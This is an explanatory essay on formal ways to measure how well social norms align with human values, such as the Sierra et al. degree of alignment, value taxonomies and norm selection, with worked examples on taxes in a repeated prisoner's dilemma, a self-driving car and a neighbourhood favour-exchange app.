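Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition of every path) ÷ (total number of transitions in those paths),

where the paths are all those possible in the normative world. For example, suppose a norm allows only two paths. One has a single transition with a preference of -0.4, and the other has three transitions with a preference of 0 each. The degree is -0.4 divided by 4, or -0.1.

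Most worlds have too many paths to list, and a world in which agents can keep acting forever has infinitely many. Sierra and colleagues therefore recommend Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates the average from randomly chosen paths. A program generates x random paths, each l transitions long, adds up the preferences and divides by x × l. It treats all available transitions as equally likely. Sierra and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, since people rarely choose their actions at random, and suggest giving likelier paths more weight when their probabilities are known.

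Relative alignment compares two norms by subtracting the second norm's degree of alignment from the first's, so it is positive if the first norm is better aligned. The same formulas work for a whole norm system, or for preferences that combine several values or agents.

### Three taxes in a repeated game

Sierra and colleagues illustrate the method with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The players, α and β, play ten rounds, and a state records how much each has won so far.

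There are three possible norms. Under n0, players pay no tax. Under n1, an incremental tax, a player pays nothing on winnings of 0 or 3, 3 on winnings of 6, and 5 on winnings of 9. Under n2, each player pays a third of their winnings. Nobody receives the revenue. The table shows what α and β keep from one round.

| Choices in the round | No tax (n0) | Incremental tax (n1) | One-third tax (n2) |
|---|---|---|---|
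| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The value is equality, for which Sierra and colleagues offer four preference functions. They range from that of a strict egalitarian to that of a player who cares only about personal gain. The egalitarian measures the inequality of a state (x, y) as

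I(x, y) = |x − y| ÷ max{x, y},

which is 0 if both players have the same amount and 1 if one of them has everything. The preference for a transition is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it. The formula is undefined at the start of the game, when both players have nothing, so we have to set the inequality there to 0.

Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games for each combination of norm, preference function and available choices, but published only the resulting rankings. With the egalitarian function, norm n1 came first and the other two norms tied whenever one player always made the same choice and the other player chose at random.

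A hand calculation, which is not in their paper, shows where this ranking comes from. Suppose α always cooperates and β defects in five of the ten rounds, the average number if β chooses at random.

| Norm | Final winnings (α, β) | Final inequality | Degree of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax (n0) | 30, 75 | 45/75 = 0.600 | -0.0600 |
| Incremental tax (n1) | 15, 35 | 20/35 = 0.571 | -0.0571 |
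| One-third tax (n2) | 20, 50 | 30/50 = 0.600 | -0.0600 |

Inequality rises from 0 to its final figure over ten rounds. The degree of alignment is the average change per round, with a rise in inequality counted as negative, so it is minus a tenth of that figure. The one-third tax doesn't change inequality because it multiplies both players' winnings by two thirds, which cancels when we divide the gap between them by the larger amount. The incremental tax reduces inequality because it takes 5/9 of what β wins by defecting alone but only half of what each player wins when both cooperate.

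The same ranking holds for any number of defections from one to nine. If β never defects or always does, all three norms tie. Averaging over all possible games, weighted by their probabilities, gives a degree of -0.0590 for n0 and n2 and -0.0564 for n1. The difference is small, so the number of sampled games matters. The random error in each estimate is about 0.0001 with 20,000 games, but it would be about 0.0015 with 100, and the program could easily rank the norms in the wrong order.

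A ranking also does not show how much better one norm is than another. If α always defects and β defects in half the rounds, the degrees are -0.0750 for n0 and n2 and -0.0571 for n1. The order is the same as before, but the incremental tax's advantage is about six times as large.

Some of the published rankings do not follow from the printed formulas. When both players choose at random, Sierra and colleagues report a three-way tie for every preference function, on the grounds that random choices lead to an egalitarian society. The players' winnings are equal on average but usually differ in any particular game. For example, if α defects alone three times, β defects alone twice, both cooperate three times and both defect twice, they finish with 51 and 42 under n0 (an inequality of 0.176) and with 27 and 23 under n1 (0.148). The incremental tax never produces more inequality than no tax and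 often produces less, so it should rank first for the egalitarian.

Another ranking, for a purely self-interested α who always cooperates, puts n0 first, n2 second and n1 last. This matches the amounts α keeps when both cooperate (6, 4 and 3). But the printed preference function measures each gain as a share of α's new total, so all three norms should tie. These discrepancies do not affect the definition of alignment, but they are a reason to check the rankings before relying on them.

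### Why only the end points count

The hand calculation did not use the order of the rounds. The degree would have been the same whether β defected in the first five rounds or the last five. The order has no effect whenever the preference for a transition is the difference between the scores of two states.

Let g(s) be the score of a state, such as minus its inequality, and let Prf(s, s′) = g(s′) − g(s). The preferences along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₗ add up to

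[g(s₁) − g(s₀)] + [g(s₂) − g(s₁)] + … + [g(sₗ) − g(sₗ₋₁)] = g(sₗ) − g(s₀).

Every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If all paths start in the same state and have length l, the degree of alignment is therefore

Algn(n, v) = (average of g(sₗ) − g(s₀)) ÷ l.

The degree thus shrinks as paths get longer. If the two players play 20 rounds and β defects in ten of them, the final inequality without a tax is again 0.6, but the degree is -0.03 instead of -0.06. Since inequality cannot change by more than 1 in total, the degree in a ten-round game lies between -0.1 and 0.1, even though the formula seems to allow anything from -1 to 1. A score of -0.06 is therefore more than halfway to the worst possible result, although it looks close to neutral. Comparing degrees calculated with different path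 lengths would also be a mistake.

The score also depends on the starting state. If the players start out equal, inequality cannot fall, so no norm can score above 0. A norm that kept them equal for all ten rounds would score 0, as would a norm that let one player get far ahead and then restored equality in the last round. If the players started out unequal, a norm that slightly reduced the inequality would get a positive score.

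These problems mostly disappear when we compare norms using the same starting state and path length. The starting score cancels in the subtraction, and dividing by the path length l does not change the order. This may be why Sierra and colleagues reported sensible rankings for the egalitarian.

The sum does not telescope for every preference function. The self-interested player, for example, measures each gain as a share of the new total. If this player's wealth grows from 10 to 20 and then to 40, each step scores 0.5 and the sum is 1, but a single step from 10 to 40 scores only 0.75. The score therefore depends on the route, although it is hard to see why someone who cares about personal gain should prefer to receive the same amount in instalments.

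Unequal weights would also prevent the scores from cancelling. Sierra and colleagues suggest that a designer might give more weight to states in the distant future, because they may matter more. A later paper, *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), mentions the opposite practice of discounting, which gives distant transitions less weight. Neither paper works out the consequences, but the choice of weights could easily reverse a ranking if a norm does harm at first and good later.

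### A safe car with a score of zero

The difference between improving a situation and keeping it good is especially clear for safety. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the definition for readers in AI safety and applies it to a self-driving car. It models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the result of an action depends only on the current state and the action.

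Their formula differs slightly from the original because it averages the preferences within each path and then over the paths, so a short path counts as much as a long one. In the example above, with one transition of -0.4 on one path and three transitions of 0 on the other, their formula gives -0.2 instead of -0.1. The two formulas give the same result if all paths have the same length.

The car can be in a safe state, in an unsafe state or in an accident, and it can drive slowly or fast. One norm requires it always to drive slowly. Barez and Torr assume that it then remains safe, so every transition has a preference of 0, and the norm's degree of alignment with safety is also 0. The other norm allows the car to drive fast in the safe state. This can take it from safe to unsafe, with a preference of -0.2, and then to an accident, with a preference of -0.4. Barez and Torr count four possible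 paths without listing them, and report an average of about -0.22. They may have used paths with averages of 0, -0.2, -0.3 and -0.4, which would give -0.225.

The ranking is right, since driving slowly is safer. But Barez and Torr describe 1 as complete alignment and -1 as complete misalignment, and on that scale a norm that keeps the car perfectly safe scores 0, halfway between the two. Because the formula measures change, a car that was never in danger has no room to improve and cannot get a positive score for safety, although a car that started in the unsafe state and slowed down would.

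The numbers also omit some of the risk. Barez and Torr say that a car driving slowly in the safe state remains safe with a probability of only 0.9, but not what happens otherwise. If the car became unsafe, the average preference for the first step would be -0.02, so the slow norm would score below 0. For the fast norm, they give probabilities of 0.8 for moving from safe to unsafe and 0.6 for moving from unsafe to an accident, but their formula does not use these because it treats all paths as equally likely.

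Barez and Torr acknowledge that equal probabilities and deterministic transitions are simplifications, that nobody can list all the paths of a large system, and that they have not tested the method empirically. They suggest extending it to uncertain transitions, which would improve the estimate of the slow norm's risk, but a perfectly safe car would still score 0.

### Scoring the final state

In their later work on designing norms for a simulated society with taxes, Montes and Sierra replaced the average change with the quality of the outcome. They use a function f, which scores each state from -1, if it strongly opposes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. A score of 0 is neutral. The degree of alignment of a norm system N with a value v is

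Algn(N, v) = E[f(out(P))],

where P is a random path under N, out(P) is the last state of that path, and E is the expected value, or average. In practice, a program simulates many paths of a fixed length, scores the last state of each, and averages the scores.

Under this formula, a norm that keeps a car safe and a norm that keeps two players equal can both score 1. The degree also no longer shrinks just because the path is longer. If two players end with the same distribution of wealth after 20 rounds as after 10, the degree is the same.

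However, the sign has a different meaning. A negative average change means that the situation got worse, while a negative final score means that the outcome is worse than whatever the designer decided to call neutral. This decision can matter a great deal, as the game without a tax shows. The players end with 30 and 75. If we convert the egalitarian's measure of inequality into a score with f = 1 − 2 × I, the result is -0.2. Montes and Sierra's paper on equilibrium instead uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality in income and wealth, which for two people leads to the score

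1 − 2 × |x − y| ÷ (x + y).

This gives 0.14 for the same 30 and 75. Both functions give 1 for perfect equality and -1 if one player has everything, and both rank the incremental tax first. But the outcome without a tax promotes equality under one function and opposes it under the other.

A final score also does not measure what the norm contributed. A society that was already equal could get a high score under a law that did nothing, or even one that made it slightly less equal. To find out whether a norm helped, we have to compare the same society with and without it, which Montes and Sierra's version of relative alignment allows.

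That comparison gives the same ranking as the average change if all paths start at the same state and have the same length, and both formulas use the same measure of the states. The average change is then the average final score minus a constant, divided by another constant. Montes and Sierra's formula therefore gives the number a clearer meaning but would not have changed the choice between the three taxes.

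### Counting what happens along the way

Neither the final score nor a telescoping average reflects harm that is later repaired. Montes and Sierra recognise that one could instead score every state on a path and take, for example, the average or the minimum. To compare these methods, consider four short drives in which a safe state scores 1, an unsafe state 0.5 and an accident 0.

| States along the drive | Average change | Final state | Average of all states | Worst state |
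|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, safe, safe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe, safe | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe, safe, safe, safe | 0.17 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Safe, safe, safe, unsafe | -0.17 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

The car that starts in danger scores best by average change. It ties by final state with the car that was always safe and the car that spent half the drive in danger. The car that was always safe ranks first alone only in the last two columns. The worst state is a natural choice for measuring safety, because a safe arrival does not make up for an earlier accident. It would be a harsh measure of equality, because one bad month would determine the score for thirty otherwise good years.

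In their paper on equilibrium, Montes and Sierra in effect use the average of the states. They keep the formula of the 2019 definition, but their preference for equality depends only on the state that a transition reaches. They explain that because the game starts from perfect equality, monitoring the inequality that develops is more useful than comparing consecutive states. The order of the rounds then matters. If α always cooperates and β defects in the first five of ten rounds, the Gini-based score averages -0.58 over the game. If β defects in the last five rounds instead, it averages 0.70. Both games end with 30 and 75, so they have the same final score and the same average change.

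Another method adds up the scores without dividing. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define alignment for a trajectory, which is a path that also records the action taken in each state. Each state-action pair has a reward for each value, and the trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of its rewards for that value. Two actions that lead to the same state can therefore get different scores, and a low reward still counts toward the sum however well the trajectory ends.

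In one example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower route by highway. The alignment with sustainability, based on fuel consumption, is -2.0 for the city route and -1.2 for the highway. A sum makes sense here because every extra kilometre uses more fuel, and an average per stretch of road would hide the extra fuel used on a long detour. A sum makes less sense for equality, because a society would appear twice as equal if it lasted twice as long.

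The sums can fall outside the range from -1 to 1, and they score behaviour rather than norms. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues build the effects of norms into the transition probabilities instead of representing norms explicitly, so an action that breaks a rule can lead to one state if someone detects it and to another if nobody does. One could still obtain a degree of alignment for a norm by averaging the sums over the trajectories that agents follow under it.

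### When agents choose their own strategies

In the example of the three taxes, Sierra and colleagues let the players choose at random, but a player who cares about a value might choose a strategy that promotes it. In their paper on equilibrium, Montes and Sierra use the prisoner's dilemma without taxes and calculate each player's degree of alignment under each combination of strategies. They call a combination an alignment equilibrium if neither player can raise their own degree by changing only their own strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium with alignment in place of winnings. A combination is Pareto optimal if no other combination would raise one player's degree without lowering the other's.

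For personal gain, they score winnings of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in a round as -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1. They first consider players who cooperate with a fixed probability in every round, and estimate the degrees of alignment from 10,000 sampled games of ten rounds. If both players value gain, the only equilibrium is for both always to defect, which gives each a degree of -1/3. Each would have 1/3 if both always cooperated, but neither player can bring that about by changing only their own strategy.

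If both players value equality, any pair of equal probabilities is an equilibrium, because each player does best by behaving like the other. The degree of alignment reaches its maximum of 1 both when they always cooperate and when they always defect, even though each player wins 60 over ten rounds by cooperating and only 30 by defecting.

If α values gain and β values equality, they again both defect. α defects to gain more, and β copies α to keep their winnings equal. If both always cooperated, the outcome would be better for α and no worse for β.

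The results change if α can react to the previous round. Montes and Sierra give α three strategies that do this, including tit-for-tat (copying β's last choice), while β still cooperates with a fixed probability. At least among the few strategies they consider, the players now settle on cooperation if α values equality and on defection if α values gain, whether β values equality or gain. Montes and Sierra leave open under what conditions an alignment equilibrium exists and how taxes or fines would shift it.

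In these calculations, each player's value stays the same throughout the game. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) use "equilibrium" in a different sense, to mean that the values of a system's members and the norms that govern them align with each other. They expect any such equilibrium to be temporary because members join and leave and both values and norms evolve. A degree of alignment calculated for a fixed population with fixed values would then become outdated even if the norm stayed the same.

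## How is a human value written down for a program?

Published guidelines for AI tend to name values without defining them, so they are little help to a designer who has to define one for a program. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that developers then have to interpret the words themselves, and may do so inconsistently across settings.

Researchers have tried several ways of writing a value down. To compare them, suppose neighbours exchange favours through an app like uHelp, and the value is equality. Three volunteers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, do twelve tasks a month between them. Last month Ana did eight, Ben three and Chloe one, written (8, 3, 1).

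### From a label to a reward

The simplest representation is a label with a place in a ranking, such as "equality, above speed". The program cannot tell from the label whether (8, 3, 1) is equal. Someone has to specify that giving each job to the least busy volunteer promotes equality and giving it to the nearest promotes speed. The program can then choose the first rule, but it cannot detect whether that person was wrong about the rule's effects. Osman and d'Inverno observe that most research on identifying people's values goes no further than such labels.

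Sierra and colleagues represent a value as a preference over states, which lets the program judge a rule by its results. If three people are dividing twelve tasks, the designer might state that (5, 4, 3) is better than (8, 3, 1), and by how much. But there are 91 ways to divide the tasks, which makes 4,095 pairs to compare. Judgements collected one pair at a time can also be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

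A scoring function avoids both problems. If m is the number of tasks that would have to change hands to make the division equal, the score can be defined as 1 − m/4. Then (4, 4, 4) scores 1, (5, 4, 3) scores 0.75, (8, 3, 1) scores 0, and (12, 0, 0) scores -1. Subtracting one score from another shows which division is preferred and by how much, and these preferences cannot form a cycle. However, the function only counts tasks. If each of Ana's eight tasks took ten minutes and Chloe's one took all day, the score would still be 0, and Chloe might reasonably object that she had worked longer than Ana.

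A reward component scores an action in a given state. For example, the app could earn 1 for giving a job to whoever has done the fewest jobs, and -1 for giving it to whoever has done the most. Reward components suit agents that learn by trial and error.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use rewards of this kind for a simulated firefighter, with one component for professionalism and another for proximity, which presumably means closeness to the people in danger. Evacuating people earns 1 for proximity. For professionalism it earns

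1 − 0.2 × (fire intensity) − 0.1 × (knowledge of the scene),

where knowledge is 1 if the firefighter has it and 0 if not. At an intensity of 3, a firefighter who knows the scene therefore earns 0.3 and one who does not earns 0.4. It seems odd to count knowledge against professionalism, and the minus sign may be a slip. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat these rewards as the true meaning of the values and test whether their algorithms can recover them, so the tests could not expose such a mistake.

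| Representation | What the designer writes down | (8, 3, 1) compared with (5, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Label with a ranking | Equality matters more than speed | No answer |
| Preference over states | (5, 4, 3) is better than (8, 3, 1) | The second is better |
| Scoring function | 1 − m/4 | 0 and 0.75 |
| Reward component | 1 for giving a job to whoever has done the fewest | Depends on the order in which the app assigned the jobs |
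| Value taxonomy | Several meanings of equality, each with a test and a weight | A weighted average of the results |

### A tree of meanings

The value taxonomy in the last row arose from a problem with the uHelp app. Its first users, a community of single mothers, understood fairness as balanced give and take. This did not suit a group that supported older people, because the older people mostly asked for help and the volunteers mostly gave it. That group understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among the volunteers.

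Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent a value as a tree that can hold both meanings. Abstract concepts are at the top, more specific ones are below them, and the lowest level consists of properties that a program can check. Each node has an importance, which in their examples runs from -1 (strong opposition) to 1. Their example is fairness, but a similar tree for equality, with invented numbers for a group of parents, could look like this:

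- Equality: 0.45
  - Equal give and take: 0.6
    - Members ask for help no more often than they offer it: 0.8
    - Members ask for help no more often than they give it: 0.4
  - Equal workload: 0.3
    - Volunteers do similar numbers of tasks: 0.3

Offering help differs from giving it because the app does not choose everyone who volunteers. If only help given counted, a member the app never chose could never ask for help.

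The structure is a directed acyclic graph, whose links run from general to specific and never form a loop. Unlike in a tree, a node can have two parents. For example, "equal treatment" can belong under both equality and social justice.

Osman and d'Inverno require a parent's importance to be an average of its children's. They argue that the order of the children should not matter, that children with the same importance should give the parent that importance too, and that raising a child's importance should never lower the parent's. They use the simple mean, so equal give and take gets (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6, and equality gets (0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.45. People need not supply every number, because a program can fill in the rest consistently, though there may be several ways to do so. If people gave only the 0.6 for equal give and take, its two properties could have 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.6 each.

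A group adapts the tree to another context by keeping the nodes and changing their importance. The group that supports older people can set the importance of both properties about asking for help to 0. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, also lets value systems vary with context and proposes learning them from examples.

The degree of alignment depends only on the properties at the bottom. For each property p, the program finds how far the behaviour satisfies it, sd(p), and multiplies this by the property's importance, I(p). The alignment is

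(sum of I(p) × sd(p) over all the properties) ÷ (number of properties).

Suppose the neighbours are considering two rules. Under the credit rule, nobody may ask for help more often than they offer it. Under the rotation rule, each job goes to the volunteer who has done the fewest. The degrees of satisfaction below are again invented.

| Property | Importance to parents | Importance to older people's group | Satisfaction under credit rule | Satisfaction under rotation rule |
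|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members ask no more often than they offer | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Members ask no more often than they give | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Volunteers do similar numbers of tasks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

For the parents, the credit rule has an alignment of 0.40 and the rotation rule 0.29. For the older people's group, the figures are 0.09 and 0.27. The groups should therefore choose different rules, even though they agree on what each rule does and both call their value equality.

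Importance, unlike alignment, passes up the tree. Once the properties have their numbers, the levels above them do not affect the alignment score. Removing the middle level would raise the importance of equality from 0.45 to 0.5 but leave every degree of alignment unchanged. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine may need only the properties, but they keep the upper levels so that people can see how the meanings relate and argue about them. A taxonomy organises several value groundings, but someone still has to write a scoring function for each property.

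Dividing by the number of properties lets properties with no importance lower the score. Two of the three properties have no importance for the older people's group, and removing them raises the rotation rule's score from 0.27 to 0.81. Osman and d'Inverno describe removing irrelevant branches as an optional way to make the tree easier to read, but it changes the score in their own example. A community satisfies two properties to degrees of 0.5 and 0.9, with importances of 1 and 0.5, and they divide by two to get 0.475. Including the tree's third property, which has zero importance, would give 0.317. Dividing by the total importance instead would remove the discrepancy whenever no importance is negative. The problem does not affect the choice between two rules scored on the same tree, but it makes scores from different trees hard to compare.

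### Values that pull against each other

Osman and d'Inverno add up each property's contribution independently. Karanik and colleagues (2024), in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making*, also account for how values interact. They follow Schwartz's circle of values, where equality falls under universalism, which is next to benevolence and opposite power.

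One model uses a fuzzy measure, which gives a weight to each value and to every set of values. The weight of a pair can be more or less than the sum of its members' weights. A formula called the Choquet integral then combines these weights with how far an action promotes each value. Grabisch describes in a review how engineers had already used such methods to compare designs and evaluate goods.

In an example with invented weights, universalism has a weight of 0.4, and benevolence and power have 0.3 each. Universalism and benevolence together have 0.8, which is more than the sum of their separate weights, while universalism and power together have only 0.5. Suppose the neighbours can either take turns assigning the work or appoint a permanent coordinator. Both options promote universalism by 0.8. Taking turns also promotes benevolence by 0.6, and appointing a coordinator also promotes power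 by 0.6.

An ordinary weighted sum gives both options 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. The Choquet integral uses the weight of the pair for the 0.6 by which an option promotes both of its values, and the weight of universalism alone for the remaining 0.2:

- Taking turns: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56
- Coordinator: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38

An option that promoted only universalism would score 0.32, so promoting power as well adds 0.06, compared with 0.18 in the weighted sum. A fuzzy measure, as usually defined, never gives a set less weight than a smaller set inside it. Under that condition, promoting an opposing value can add less to the total but cannot lower it.

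With ten values, a designer would have to weigh 1,022 different sets, not counting the empty set and the full set. Schwartz's theory can supply a pattern for these weights, but using it risks counting the same conflict twice. If a coordinator's power makes the group less equal, the option should already score lower on universalism. If it doesn't, it is not obvious why the option should lose credit just because power and universalism usually conflict. Karanik and colleagues illustrate the model with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which shows how the calculation behaves but not whether people would agree with its results.

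### Do the formulas capture what people mean?

Researchers have rarely tested whether any of these representations matches what people mean by a value. Supporters of the taxonomy mainly appeal to its fit with social psychology, and *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), a longer account of the taxonomy, maps the model to that literature. This fit is a reason to include importance in the model, for example, but it can't show that a particular formula expresses a particular group's idea of fairness.

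The discussions with uHelp's users are better evidence. Fairness emerged as an important value in design meetings, and the group supporting older people rejected the first definition, which shows that people can use the same label to mean different things. But Osman and d'Inverno do not report asking either group whether the resulting scores matched their own judgements, and the three individual users whose trees they combine are imaginary.

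Such a check could have caught a mistake in the printed formulas. In words, fairness means not asking for more help than one volunteers, but the formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1. The degree of satisfaction rises with that ratio, so the member who asks for the most help relative to what they offer gets the best score. The earlier paper, with its 125% limit, had the correct direction. The formula is still reversed in the revision that Osman and d'Inverno posted in February 2026. They expect AI to learn such trees and ordinary users to approve or reject parts of them without going into every detail. Users who looked only at the labels would not notice a reversed ratio.

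In *ValuePilot* (2025), a value-driven model matched people's choices of action in new scenarios better than several language models did, including GPT-5. This is useful evidence about what people decide, but less useful evidence about what they mean by a value. A program could correctly predict that people will give the next job to Ben because he lives nearby, and still be wrong about what they consider equal.

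*User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to find out what professionals mean by a value. It covers four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The researchers began with several months of discussions with three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, who are also co-authors.

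For beneficence and non-maleficence, they compare the patient's condition before and after treatment, using variables such as pain, frailty and expected survival. In the simplest version, the program adds up the improvements. They report that the discussions produced clear equations for these two principles, but print only a general form and leave the exact functions to a larger study.

Autonomy is treated as a matter of duty. The doctors identified three norms: inform patients unless they prefer not to know, respect their wishes about treatment, and do not pressure them. But the three variables meant to represent these norms record whether the patient understood the instructions, received information about the treatments, and decided without pressure. None records whether the doctor followed the patient's decision, so a formula using only these variables could give the highest autonomy score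 to a treatment the patient had refused. Justice has no variables, because judging it requires comparing a patient's treatment with that of others.

The larger study starts from 75 real cases. Five professionals pick out those in which the principles might conflict, and the researchers vary these to create about 150 artificial cases. Ten doctors and nurses take part in two phases. In the first, each sees 15 cases with a diagnosis and a proposed treatment, and predicts how the patient's condition will change. In the second, each judges 45 different cases without seeing the diagnosis, and says whether the treatment promotes, demotes or does not affect each principle, so that three people judge every case. Finally, a program searches for the arithmetic formula that best fits the answers, with a penalty for complexity.

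Asking about concrete cases is sensible, since few doctors could write an equation for beneficence. Three judges per case could also show how far professionals agree. But the researchers expect the diagnosis to make no difference to these judgements, and hiding it from the judges is a poor way to check. The plan also sets aside no cases for testing the formula on answers that were not used to find it. And as printed, presumably by mistake, the search allows the participant's own answer as one of the formula's inputs, so the simplest perfect formula would just repeat that answer.

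Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite this work as inferring alignment functions for the four principles. The cited paper describes how to infer them but reports no answers from the ten participants and no fitted formula for any principle.

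## How can a program choose the best set from a list of norms?

A degree of alignment scores a set of norms already chosen, but a regulator often has to decide first which proposals to enact. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) is motivated by cities that invite residents to propose rules online. Madrid's website had more than two thousand proposals at the time, and some proposals in a list that long are bound to conflict or overlap. In what this group of mostly Barcelona-based researchers calls norm selection, a program takes a list of candidate norms and picks the set that best supports a society's values.

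### Which norms can go together

The program first needs to know how the candidate norms relate to one another. Two norms can be incompatible or substitutable (either can replace the other), or one can generalise the other. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues use airport border control as their example.

| Norm | Cannot go with | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free crossing: everyone may cross without doing anything else | Passport, form for all | 0 | Free movement |
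| Passport: everyone must register a passport | Free crossing, form for all | 2 | Safety |
| Form for all: everyone must fill in a form | All the others | 5 | Safety |
| Form for locals | Form for all, form for visitors | 2 | Safety |
| Form for visitors | Form for all, form for locals | 2 | Safety |

A set of norms is sound if it contains no conflicts and no redundancy. The form for locals and the form for visitors do not conflict, but together they amount to the form for all, so the program may not choose both. The largest sound sets therefore pair one of these forms with either free crossing or passport registration.

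Free crossing conflicts with the form for locals, since locals cannot both cross without doing anything else and have to fill in a form. The example allows the two norms together because it declares free crossing incompatible with the general form but not with the narrower ones, and the program does not infer the other conflicts. A later version of the example declares those conflicts too.

### Three aims in one sum

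Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues write the choice as a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum within certain limits. Each norm has a variable that is 1 if the program selects it and 0 if not. The limits keep the set sound and within a budget b. For any set S that contains at least one norm, the sum is

w₁ × R(S)/Rmax + w₂ × (1 − C(S)/b) + w₃ × V(S)/Vmax,

where the three weights add up to 1. R(S) is the set's representation power, which measures how many of the proposals it stands for. In one version, a norm counts for itself and for every norm it generalises, so the form for all counts as three. C(S) is the total cost, which can include political as well as financial costs, and V(S) is the support for values. Rmax and Vmax scale the first and last terms so that they are comparable.

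The budget limits which sets of norms the regulator can afford. It also changes how much cost matters, because the formula divides costs by the budget. Suppose free crossing costs 6, because an unchecked border would annoy neighbouring countries, and the regulator gives equal weight to representation and cost and none to values. With a budget of 5, the best choice is a single norm that costs 2. With a budget of 10, the best choice is the form for all, which costs 5. The regulator could already afford that form with the smaller budget, but its cost matters less with the larger one.

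The program calculates the support for values by turning their ranking into weights. Each value's weight is 1 plus the weights of all the values below it, so three ranked values get weights of 4, 2 and 1. A norm's support is the total weight of the values it promotes, and a set's support is the sum of its norms' support. If free movement ranks above safety and only values matter, the program picks free crossing and one of the narrower forms, with a score of 2 + 1 = 3.

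### Partial rankings and negative support

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, let a norm demote a value as well as promote it, with a degree of support from -1 to 1. They also let the regulator leave some values unranked relative to each other. The weight of a value v becomes

u(v) = ε + (sum of the weights of the values immediately below v),

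where ε is a random number between 0 and 1 that the program draws for each value to avoid ties. These weights grow more slowly than the earlier ones. If every ε were 1, four ranked values would get 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the top value would no longer outweigh the other three together.

With negative support, free crossing in the border example now fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other norms do the reverse. Free crossing then has a small positive score and every other norm has a negative score of the same size, so the best set is free crossing alone. The paper instead reports free crossing with one of the narrower forms, as in 2017, although their scores would add up to zero.

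Finding the best sound set is NP-hard, so large cases can be slow, as with social laws for robots. Serramia and colleagues therefore tested a commercial solver, CPLEX, on randomly generated lists of norms. They ran 27,000 tests without values on an ordinary desktop computer. The hardest types of problem took 1.6 seconds on average with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Incompatible norms made problems harder, while generalisations made them easier, because choosing a general norm rules out all the narrower ones beneath it.

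They then added values to the hardest type of problem. With 5,000 norms, the median time rose from 199 to 227 seconds when they assigned values to norms at random. It fell from 199 to 191 seconds when 80% of the norms supported the least preferred values, presumably because the solver could discard those norms early.

These times are short enough for real consultations. Serramia and colleagues mention the French website Parlement et Citoyens, where eleven consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017. But the times do not include preparing the input. Someone has to find the conflicts among the proposals, and a list of 1,411 contains almost a million pairs. Serramia and colleagues left automatic discovery of these relations to future work.

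### One important norm against three lesser ones

A more basic problem with adding up support is that it can reject the only norm that supports the most important value. Suppose norm A supports that value, while B, C and D each support the second most important. B, C and D are compatible with one another, but A is incompatible with all three. With weights of 2 and 1, A scores 2 and the others score 3 together, so the program rejects A. The top value outweighs all the lower ones combined when each is counted once, but several norms can support the same lower value.

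The 2018 method's result is partly random. If no norm demotes anything, the program chooses A only if the random number for the top value is more than twice the one for the second. This happens a quarter of the time if the program draws both numbers uniformly, so running it again could change the regulations.

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, pointed out this problem in their earlier work. In their version of the border example, a passport check, a security check and a form together outscore free crossing 3 to 2, although free movement ranks first. They also argued that regulators rarely know how strongly a norm supports a value, and that turning their judgements into numbers is prone to errors and bias.

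Their alternative needs only a ranking of values and a list of which norms promote which values. It first ranks the individual norms with lex-cel, a method from social choice theory (the study of how to combine preferences). The better of two norms is the one that promotes more values in the top rank, with lower ranks used only to break ties. A new method, anti-lex-cel, then ranks sets of norms in the same way. The set with more top-ranked norms ranks higher, and the second rank only breaks ties. In the example, A has one norm in the top rank and none in the second, written (1, 0), while B, C and D together have (0, 3). A therefore ranks higher, and would even against a thousand norms like B.

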